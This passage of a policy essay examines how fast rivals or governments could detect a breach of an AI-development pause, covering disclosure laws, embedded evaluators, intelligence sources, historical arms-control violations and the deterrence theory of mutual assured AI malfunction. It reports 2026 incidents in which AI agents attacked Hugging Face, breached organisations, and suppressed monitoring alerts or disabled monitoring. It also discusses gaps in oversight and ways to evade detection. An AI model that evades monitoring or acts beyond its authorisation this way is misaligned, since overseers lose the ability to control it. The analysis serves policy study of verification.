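A breakout would also rarely count as an incident. New York's definition covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. A company that breaks a promise to a competitor by secretly resuming training has caused none of these. CalMatters reports that advocates of regulation want California to lower its threshold because the law may not cover even the hacking incidents of 2026.

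In New York, a developer has to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, so a developer could use a new model for its own research for months without publishing anything about it. The quarterly summaries do cover internal use, so a regulator might notice that a stronger model exists. But they concern catastrophic risk, so a large developer could double its research speed without having to report the speedup itself.

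Even if a regulator noticed a breakout, it might not tell the rival. New York's office must restrict access to reports on internal use, which are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law, but it may pass them to other government bodies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that California may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. The public receives only annual summaries, from 2027 in California and from 2028 in New York. New York's will be anonymised, and Johnson (2025), a technology reporter at CalMatters, points out that California's will be too, so readers will not learn which models were involved.

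These rules could make the US government better informed about American laboratories than the laboratories are about each other, but they give foreign governments almost no information. Reports to American regulators would matter for a commitment between the US and China only if the US agreed to share them and China believed them.

California's government proposed a stricter system in November 2026. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that it would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, widen incident reporting, and let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Licensed verifiers would give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. That could make checks more frequent and harder to fool, but the recommendations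 have no force until the legislature acts, and the unredacted findings would go to the state rather than to rivals. IFP instead recommends that companies publish information on trends in the automation of AI research, which a rival could use directly if it trusted the figures.

### Delays in the incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 provide actual dates. In each, AI agents did something without authorisation, and the outside world learned of it later.

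| Incident | When it happened | When outsiders learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI | 5 days; 10 days |
| Intrusion into a Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September, when the government was told | 12 weeks |
| Breaches of three organisations by Anthropic's models | From April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
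| Incident involving Google's Gemini | May | Confirmed about 19 September | 3½ to 4½ months |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed the attack before anyone had publicly identified the attacker. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. Outsiders therefore had OpenAI's explanation ten days after the attack began. Even though the attack was already public, independent confirmation took 46 days, until METR published the findings of an outside investigation on 26 August.

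Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators had only six days on site, two at first and the rest after two further invitations. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or missing key details, according to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators. AI tools can shorten *p* by making an inspection faster, but if they overlook things, they also lower *q*, which offsets some of the gain.

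In the other three cases, outsiders waited about three months or longer to learn of the incident. The delay in the Anthropic case comes from the company's own disclosure, which Anadolu Agency covered in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A breakout that remained unknown for that long would use up an entire three-month window. The four known cases probably understate the typical delay, because the table omits incidents that nobody has discovered yet.

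Legal powers don't guarantee a quick answer either. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. When he sued the company on 16 November, his office said OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but had not answered the office's detailed questions about those incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, published a technical report and notified the affected organisations.

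These cases are an imperfect guide to breakouts because the agents acted without authorisation and the companies were not concealing a research programme. A company that deliberately broke a commitment would have a strong motive to delay disclosure. There would also be no victim like Hugging Face to raise the alarm, because the company would be training a model on its own computers. But a large research programme could be easier to detect, since it runs for months and involves many people who might talk, whereas a few agents can act over a weekend without their developer noticing. The lag in detecting a breakout could therefore be shorter or longer than the measured delays, though these cases show that a lag of several months is possible even when the company has less to hide.

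If a developer's logs are incomplete, the developer could miss activity on its own systems, and an auditor who relies on those logs would miss it too. In the lawsuit, Bonta cites an October report by OpenAI that its internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

### What embedded evaluators would change

An *embedded evaluator* works inside a company for weeks or months, with access to its internal systems and staff. Such an evaluator could follow a project almost continuously, reducing *I* to days. The chance of detection should also rise, because a new training run leaves traces that a visitor would miss in computing budgets, meeting notes and conversations. METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic shows that outsiders with internal data can estimate the speed-up that determines the breakout window.

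Anthropic has granted the broadest access so far. On 15 October 2026 it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. METR may still notice a training run without seeing the architecture, but it could find it harder to judge how much stronger the new model will be. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

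Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR. It is developing three tiers, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will fund this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A rival might reasonably give less weight to a clean report from Faculty because of these financial ties.

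OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September, but the agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November are narrower. The details below come mainly from the announcements reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Time and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
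| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One selected run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

This is useful safety work, but little of it would reveal a breakout. thezvi objects that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR could study the selected training run in detail and learn nothing about another run that OpenAI had promised not to start. For a conditional commitment, *q* depends on whether the evaluator is allowed to examine all of the company's computing and research. If a team can examine only one run, its *q* is close to zero for everything else.

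Limits on whom assessors can talk to also reduce the chance of detection. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can talk substantively, so an employee with evidence of a secret project would be foolish to use that channel. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that the field has no standards yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

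Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed went further and argued that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants. All three had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation. thezvi adds that OpenAI ostensibly dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration, and that the dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking to assessors. Evaluators who depend on candid conversations have reason to worry about that effect, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

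### What evaluators may tell outsiders

An evaluator's findings help the rival only if the evaluator may share them. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly dispute them without revealing what they conceal. Evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo provides for two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A rival would get a warning from such a refusal, but probably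 not evidence strong enough to justify abandoning an agreement. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models most likely to matter in a breakout.

Publication has been slow. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They made the exercise public on 22 October, 72 days after it ended, and Reuters covered it that day in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information and not to disclose the redactions independently.

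Reviews of documents have taken about as long. METR published its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on 8 May, at least 69 days after the report came out. METR had access to material that other readers lacked. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions five passages missing from the public version and answers from Anthropic to more than two dozen questions.

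An evaluator's relationship with a company can affect what it publishes as well as when. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot exercise with several AI companies, METR sent participants a draft one week before the planned publication date to notify them, not to seek their approval. But METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced the process. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim, and offered companies a "silent exit", which let them leave the assessment without public notice. When such an exit is available, a company's rivals cannot treat the absence of bad news as reassurance.

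Waiting for a public report instead of being told directly can more than triple a rival's detection lag, even when the auditors have the same access. Suppose an embedded team does the equivalent of one thorough check a week, each with a 50% chance of catching a breakout. By the formula, the team catches the breakout after 10.5 days on average. If the rival then waits 72 days for a public report, the mean lag is about 82 days, or 2.7 months. If the team instead takes half a month to confirm the finding and then tells the rival at once, the mean lag is 26 days.

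Amodei's proposals for legislation could help with this. They would require embedded evaluators with employee-like access and might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If evaluators could warn others within 26 days of the start of that wait, a rival would usually know about the model before the developer used it to speed up research. With an 82-day lag, the warning could come after a 60-day wait had ended. These timings apply only if the developer observes the waiting period even while breaking its other promises, which a determined violator would not do.

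AI companies have an understandable reason to resist quick disclosure to competitors. Reuters reports that they fear evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, and evidence of a breakout may contain such information. A short notice that a company has exceeded an agreed limit would reveal much less than a full report. But the rival would have to trust the evaluator's judgement without seeing the evidence, so the evaluator's independence would matter more.

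Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners in the largest banks. Those examiners report to an authority that can order a bank to change what it does, so competing banks don't need to see the findings. An AI company that has to enforce a rival's commitment itself can't respond to a violation until someone tells it about the violation.

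## Measuring the lag of intelligence on hidden projects

Inspectors and embedded evaluators can only examine projects they know about. For hidden projects, the detection lag depends mainly on intelligence services, so most of the evidence concerns states. A company cannot lawfully tap a rival's communications or plant spies among its staff, so it would have to rely on public evidence or on intelligence its government shares.

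A state can break out by building a secret data centre, which takes months and requires land, power and many chips. A state or a company can also run forbidden research in a known data centre. Most intelligence sources are far better at detecting the construction of a data centre than the research done inside one.

### What each source can see

| Source | New facility | Change of use in a known facility | Research result |
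|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and heat | Often, during construction | Rarely | No |
| Electricity use | Yes, if it is large | Sometimes, from close by | Very little |
| Chip sales and customs records | Indirectly, through missing chips | No | No |
| Human sources | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intercepted communications | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the right people discuss it |

A large data centre needs power lines and cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph during construction. Once the centre is running, infrared sensors may pick up its waste heat. Neither kind of image shows what the chips are computing.

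Planning documents can reveal a site even earlier. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* relays a Bloomberg report that local authorities, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, had approved data centres for more than 115,000 chips that the United States restricts from export to China. One state-owned site in Yiwu County was to hold 70% of the capacity. Strider, a company that sells intelligence, counted more than 750 exaFLOPS of projected Chinese capacity in its *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), well above official targets. But these projects were not secret. A state that wanted to hide a data centre would keep it out of planning records, and might put it underground or inside an existing factory.

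**Electricity use** is harder to disguise. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that, so half a million H100s would need about 700 megawatts, the output of a large power station. More efficient chips would need less. The grid operator would notice such a load, but a foreign intelligence service would have to obtain the operator's data, and the data centre's owner could avoid the grid by installing its own generators.

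An observer close to a site can learn more from its electricity use. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes specialists who analyse a facility's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues to the design of the models inside. Training a large model makes thousands of chips work and pause together, so power use can swing sharply, whereas the load from serving customers follows demand through the day. An observer might therefore notice when a known data centre switches between serving customers and training. But the owner can smooth out the swings, and if the commitment still allows some training, signs of training don't prove a violation.

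**Chip records** can reveal an unexplained stock of hardware, but usually long after someone has acquired it. Gregory Allen, of the think tank CSIS, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that, according to industry sources, large-scale smuggling of H100s into China was under way by early 2024. He noted that journalists had interviewed members of eight smuggling networks by mid-2024. A year later, CNAS (2025), another think tank, still had only patchy data on the quantities. Its search of three Chinese marketplaces found 132 listings, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS urged the Commerce Department and intelligence agencies to measure the trade.

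In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Two years after smuggling became a large business, the high end of the best public estimate was still more than five times the low end. Intelligence agencies may have better figures, but the request from CNAS suggests that they lacked a good count in 2025.

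Tracing individual shipments is slower and finds far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It published the finding in September 2026, at least eight months after the last shipment. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, or about 450 chips at roughly $30,000 each, which is less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate.

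**Human sources** can report on anything they have access to, including a change of plan or a new research result. How soon they report it depends largely on whether they were already in place when it happened. An agent who already works in a laboratory might report a breakout within days, while an intelligence service that starts recruiting after the breakout may need years. *AI Frontiers* describes operations, which can last years, in which an attacker tries to recruit people at every level of an AI project.

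AI may make spies more valuable and harder to run. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap but fill it with disinformation and noise, so intelligence services will depend more on people. It also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where case officers, who handle spies, will operate.

**Intercepted communications** could be the fastest source, because researchers tend to discuss a result as soon as they get it. But a careful project would keep those discussions on an isolated network or in a closed room. Analysts also have to understand what they intercept. A message saying that a new training method works on small models could describe a decisive breakthrough or one of the many ideas that fail at a larger scale.

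The Chinese company DeepSeek is a useful test because it did not hide its work. Its R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025, even though the company had been publishing papers on its earlier models. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) cites a judgement in *The Cipher Brief* that US intelligence had apparently not gone beyond initial research. DeepSeek said it had trained its models only on the weaker H800 chip, which it could buy legally for part of 2023. Allen asked in his testimony whether that was true, so outsiders could disagree about how much hardware had produced a model even after its public release.

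A secret Chinese result would be harder still to assess. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Michael Kuiken, a member of the congressionally chartered US-China commission, said he assumes China's "best is behind the curtain". That is a sensible assumption for planning, but it is not evidence of a hidden model. In one of three scenarios in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, China's counterpart to Anthropic's Mythos stays inside laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours about it.

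### Hidden buildings and hidden research

The time needed to build a secret data centre protects the honest party because it lengthens the breakout window. Suppose construction takes 12 months, after which the project moves at twice the ordinary pace while its rival stays paused. If a six-month lead is decisive, the window is 15 months, with a year of building and three months of research. An intelligence service that needs ten months to produce trusted evidence leaves the honest party five months to respond. If the same project starts in an existing data centre, the window is only three months, and the evidence arrives seven months too late.

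The ten-month lag is also optimistic in the second case, because the early signs are missing. Nobody has poured concrete, diverted chips or connected a new power line. Some staff have changed projects, and the computer logs show different jobs, but only an insider can read those logs. If the developer moved chips from customers to research, the customers might notice slower service or higher prices. If the breakout is a better algorithm tested on chips researchers already use, outsiders may see no change until the results appear.

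States therefore cannot rely on satellites to police a limit on research as they can to look for a missile silo. A commitment that allows large data centres to keep running needs people or monitoring devices inside them. Intelligence agencies then only have to look for chips located elsewhere, and the estimates for that task are more encouraging.

### Plan A's estimates of hidden chips

The most detailed public estimates accompany *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree on a slowdown called Plan A. A supplement on covert projects estimates how many chips China could keep out of the agreed monitoring system.

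Most existing chips would be easy to find. About 99% of AI computing power is in large, declarable data centres, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. Investigators could trace many of the remaining chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures Nvidia's chips. The project expects to track down 98.5% of all chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Scott Alexander, who wrote it, also helped write Plan A, so the article is not an independent check of the estimate.

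Phones and home computers are a less realistic place to hide AI training. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* estimates that secret training on them would require 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

The supplement also estimates that if China began a competent effort to divert chips one year before the deal, it could secretly hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power when the deal starts (an 80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for later detection. Even without unambiguous evidence, American analysts could have strong suspicions throughout.

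The median hoard of 1.5 million H100-equivalents would be only about 0.75% of the world total, which the scenario assumes is about 200 million at the start of 2029. It would still be more than twice Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. In the branch of the scenario where China attempts a covert project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

One reader asked why such a project would need more than ten years for work that an open race would finish in about one. The AI Futures Project replied that the difference comes from computing power, since about half of the 200 million would be doing AI research in an open race, while the hidden project has half a million. Gan's assumption that research pace grows with the square root of computing power gives a rough check.

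| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Share of the 100 million used in open research | Pace compared with open research | Time for one year of open research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.5% | 7% | 14 years |
| 1.5 million | 1.5% | 12% | 8 years |

These figures are broadly consistent with Alexander's statement that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If that is right, intelligence services could take several years to find a secret data centre and still comfortably pass the timeliness test.

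But the result depends heavily on how much work remains when the deal begins. In Gan's equations, the last quarter of the path to superhuman research takes about a month at full speed. At the paces in the table, the smaller hidden project would finish that quarter in 14 months and the larger one in eight. A researcher at the AI Futures Project, discussing the plan, likewise said that covert projects become much more worrying if the deal starts deep into an intelligence explosion. In the scenario, the deal starts about a year before AI automates coding.

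Better algorithms would also help a hidden project. Plan A makes AI research public, so a secret laboratory could copy much of it, but not the computing power. Plan A therefore aims for most permitted progress to come from more chips. If the secret laboratory made its own discovery that let it do ten times as much with the same hardware, its 1.5 million chips would do the work of 15 million, and on the square-root assumption its pace would rise from 12% to 39% of open research. However, a commenter noted that chips probably wear out after about five years of use. Replacing them would create a new trail of purchases.

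In its scenario, the AI Futures Project estimates a chance of under 10% that a covert project would both stay hidden and advance fast enough, and concludes that an attempt would not be worthwhile. A reader replied on its blog that China might gain even if its covert project failed, because the deal would have slowed America down in the meantime. This doesn't change the odds of success, but it is a good objection to the conclusion, because low odds alone may not deter an attempt.

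The estimates of detection time are much less precise than the estimates of chips. The team expects that by 2040, about ten years after the pause takes effect, lie detectors and privacy-preserving monitoring will have made both sides very confident that no covert project exists. The team is less sure about detection without these tools, but still thinks the United States would very likely discover a project of half a million chips. Team members acknowledge that they had different intuitions about covert projects, that substantial uncertainty remains, and that further work could improve the analysis a good deal.

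A high chance of eventual detection may also be of little use if detection comes too late. A commenter who preferred to dismantle the world's chip factories put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70%, but gave no time limit. If the chance is 70% over five years, with a constant chance of detection each month, that monthly chance is about 2%, the mean lag is 50 months, and the chance of detection within the first three months is only 6%. If it is 70% over two years, the mean lag is 20 months and the three-month chance is 14%. Either rate would be adequate against a hidden project that needs ten years, but too slow against a software breakout with a three-month window, even if spies were as good at finding it.

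### How long past violations took to establish

Four weapons programmes show how long states have taken to detect concealed violations, and how much of the delay came after the first suspicion. In the table, "exposure" means the first public accusation or disclosure.

| Programme | Start | Early suspicion | Exposure | Start to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment of uranium | About 1982 | General suspicion of a bomb programme in the 1980s; of this method only in 1991 | June–July 1991 | 9 years |
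| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | About 2001 | By mid-2002 | August 2002 | 1 to 2 years |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow | 2007 by Iran's account, earlier by the IAEA's | Several years before exposure, according to US officials | September 2009 | At least 2 years |
| Soviet biological weapons, after the treaty banning them took force | 1975 | Mid-1970s | March 1980 | 5 years |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | Mid-2000s | By May 2013 | July 2014 | About 9 years |

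Iraq hid its nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was regularly inspecting its declared nuclear material. Western governments suspected that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb, but they missed the electromagnetic separators, an old and inefficient technology that few analysts expected anyone to use. Inspectors found the equipment only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to accept more intrusive inspections. A defector's information helped direct them, and in June 1991 they photographed the equipment on trucks as Iraqi soldiers tried to remove it. Iraq admitted the programme the next month. An AI violator could also escape notice by using a method that the other side has dismissed.

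Natanz and Fordow were large construction projects, the kind that satellites detect best. An exiled opposition group revealed Natanz in August 2002, and IAEA officials visited it in February 2003. But construction came late in Iran's enrichment effort. The IAEA reported in November 2003 that Iran had been developing centrifuge enrichment for 18 years, so the research had stayed hidden from inspectors many times longer than the plant.

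At Fordow, the delay came from uncertainty about what the site was for. Iran was digging into a mountain near Qom, and American officials later said they had watched the site for several years while gathering proof that it was an enrichment plant. President Obama and the leaders of Britain and France accused Iran publicly on 25 September 2009, four days after Iran had told the IAEA about the plant. The evidence took years to gather but still came before the plant began enriching uranium in late 2011, because a centrifuge plant also takes years to build.

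The **Soviet Union** expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, and hid much of it in Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation. Satellite images prompted suspicions in the mid-1970s. In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and the United States publicly raised the outbreak with Moscow in March 1980. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme far larger than intelligence services had thought. President Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992. In 1994, Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of a military site.

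Many of the buildings had been in view for years, because a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory. A data centre training a forbidden model also looks like one training a permitted model, so the Soviet case is closer to a software breakout than the Iranian plants are. The best evidence in the Soviet case came from a person who had worked inside.

The 9M729 is a ground-launched cruise missile that the United States said broke the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In November 2018, Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had disguised its tests. Russia flew the missile beyond the treaty's 500-kilometre limit from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some kinds of missile, and flew it a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Each test could look legitimate, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden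 range. A developer could similarly divide a forbidden training run into permitted pieces.

The United States raised the missile with Russia privately in May 2013, accused it publicly in July 2014, and won formal agreement from all its NATO allies in December 2018. If a response required those allies' consent, it took five and a half years to get from a private complaint to evidence the allies trusted. Some of that time was spent on diplomacy and on protecting intelligence sources, so the interval includes political delay as well as delay from a lack of proof.

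Like the AI incidents of 2026, these cases exclude anything still undiscovered. But they may overstate the lag, because an intelligence service may know of a programme long before its government says so. They are still useful as a rough guide to scale. Exposure took one to nine years, while the windows calculated from this year's measurements of AI acceleration are two to five months if the honest party has paused fully. Only a hidden project as slow as the one in Plan A would leave time for intelligence services to find it at the historical pace.

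### From suspicion to trusted evidence

Suspicion lasted so long in these cases partly because each sign had an innocent explanation. Bayes' rule shows how this lengthens the lag. Suppose a government first thinks there is a 5% chance its rival is cheating. It then sees a sign, such as an unexplained purchase of chips, that appears in 80% of cases where a rival is cheating and 20% of cases where it isn't. The sign is four times as likely if the rival is cheating, so it multiplies the odds of cheating by four.

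| Independent signs seen | Chance that the rival is cheating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 4 | 93% |

If a government needs four signs of a breakout to reach the 90% confidence it requires to act, and one arrives every two months after the breakout begins, it has grounds for suspicion after two months but trusted evidence only after eight. A report from a well-placed agent could replace several weaker signs, which is why defectors mattered so much in Iraq and the Soviet Union.

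The signs also have to be independent. Satellite images of a building, records of its power supply and reports of its cooling equipment may all reflect the same ordinary data centre, in which case the three together provide little more evidence than one. Analysts who overlook this will reach 90% confidence too early and risk accusing an honest rival.

How sure a government needs to be before it responds depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If failing to respond to a real breakout does harm *M* and responding to a false alarm does harm *C*, the government should respond once the probability of a breakout exceeds *C*/(*C* + *M*). If the two harms are equal, it should wait until the probability passes 50%, which takes three signs. If a missed breakout is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 10%, and one sign is enough. The detection lag is then only two months,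 but about five out of six responses would be against a rival that had kept its word.

If the response is to restart a paused training programme, such mistakes are bad but partly reversible. The rival can invite inspectors to show that the suspicion was unfounded, and both sides can pause again. Destroying the rival's data centres is much harder to reverse.

### The dispute over Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

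Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a theory of deterrence that relies on such a response. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence could dominate every other state, so no great power would let a rival get there first. Instead, it would sabotage the rival's project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and using missiles as a last resort. Because each side expects this, neither tries to dominate the other.

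Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the situation between the AI powers, since data centres are relatively easy to attack. They would make it more stable by improving communication and verification between rivals, preparing methods of sabotage, and building data centres far from cities. MAIM does not require a promise to slow down, but like a conditional commitment, it works only if a state detects a rival's project in time to respond. Sabotage may take effect faster than restarting AI development, which leaves more time for detection.

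In *AI Frontiers*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects that states cannot observe each other's progress well enough for this. Chips, computing power and data centres are poor measures of how close a project is to superintelligence, because new algorithms, architectures or ways of learning from data can matter just as much. His main example is DeepSeek's R1. Progress may also come in bursts, so a laboratory may finish a breakthrough before its rivals have understood the first reports. Research is also spread across many laboratories, often with several sites each, which stretches the resources of any intelligence service.

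Arnold expects both kinds of error. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, or it might miss a powerful new architecture. Each side also knows that the other could strike by mistake, which gives it a reason to strike first. In the threshold above, fear of a missed breakout raises *M* until a government is willing to act on very little evidence.

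The lag probably also differs between the two countries. Arnold thinks Chinese spies have an easier task, because security at Western laboratories is lax and open societies place more limits on domestic counterintelligence. American analysts can study the models that Chinese companies release openly, but infiltrating those companies is much harder. An arrangement that gives China timely warning could therefore leave the United States without it. Spying could also add to the danger, because agents who monitor a rival's progress can steal discoveries that would speed up their own side's work.

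Hendrycks defended the theory against its critics later in 2025, in an article with Adam Khoja whose title calls AI deterrence "our best option". In the July 2026 discussion of Plan A, he complained that the AI Futures Project had failed to cite MAIM, and pointed out that a third of the original discussion of MAIM had dealt with verification and how several countries could carry it out. He was not answering Arnold, but the point bears on Arnold's objection, because states that cannot see enough by spying could agree to show each other more. Arnold had already replied to one version of this idea, noting that the original proposal left part of the verification to AI-assisted tools in the far future, which may not exist until after AI has passed the critical thresholds.

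Plan A also includes a threat of mutual destruction, limited to computing power, and it faces a similar objection. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, contrasts AI with nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each nuclear power knows that the other can detect one. The equivalent warning for an AI takeoff would be a judgment by a panel of experts, who are notorious for disagreeing, that one had probably begun. A government that doubts whether its rival could recognise a real breakout will be less afraid to attempt one. It will also worry that the rival might use the threat for an unrelated reason, such as having an economy that depends less on AI chips.

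Whether Hendrycks or Arnold has the better case depends largely on which kind of breakout a state fears. Hendrycks has the better case if superintelligence requires a new and enormous data centre, because the building will be visible for months and every rival will understand its purpose. Arnold does if a laboratory can reach superintelligence with better algorithms in a data centre it already has, because a rival would know exactly which site to target but have no reliable way to tell whether it should. The 2026 evidence gives more weight to the second possibility. METR is confident that growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration it measured at Anthropic, so counting new buildings in satellite images would not have revealed it.

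## Measuring the lag of public evidence

A rival without inspectors or spies has to rely on what becomes public: released models, benchmark scores, research papers, job advertisements, leaks, and figures that companies publish about themselves. This evidence matters most to companies. Nearly all the examples with dates come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The lag has three parts. A developer takes time to reveal a model, others take time to test it, and it may take several results to distinguish a faster trend from ordinary variation.

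### How long models stay inside the company

According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, the chatbot used technology that was nearly a year old. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, competition pushed companies to release models almost as soon as they had trained them, and the gap between public and internal models narrowed quickly.

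By 2026 companies had a new reason to keep a model to themselves, because it could help build its successor.

| Model | Earliest dated sign inside the company | Public account | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026, when METR tested an early version | April 2026 | Up to two months |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Training ended in July 2026 | August 2026, in a Risk Report | Up to two months |
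| Anthropic's Model 3 | Training ended in August or September 2026 | 5 November 2026, in METR's report | Five weeks to three months |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | Training ended in September or October 2026 | 5 November 2026, in METR's report | One week to two months |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | No date given | By 6 October 2026 | Unknown |

The dates for the three numbered models come from The Indian Express's account of METR's report. The delays may be underestimates, because a developer can use an early version of a model before training ends. Anthropic staff may also have used Mythos Preview before METR tested it.

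The OpenAI model is harder to date. On 6 October the company published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presumably describes the same model. He says staff had been giving open problems to OpenAI's models for more than a year, and that solutions began to arrive one after another following an upgrade, but he doesn't say when the upgrade happened. Rivals therefore learned what the model could do before its release, but not how long OpenAI had been using it.

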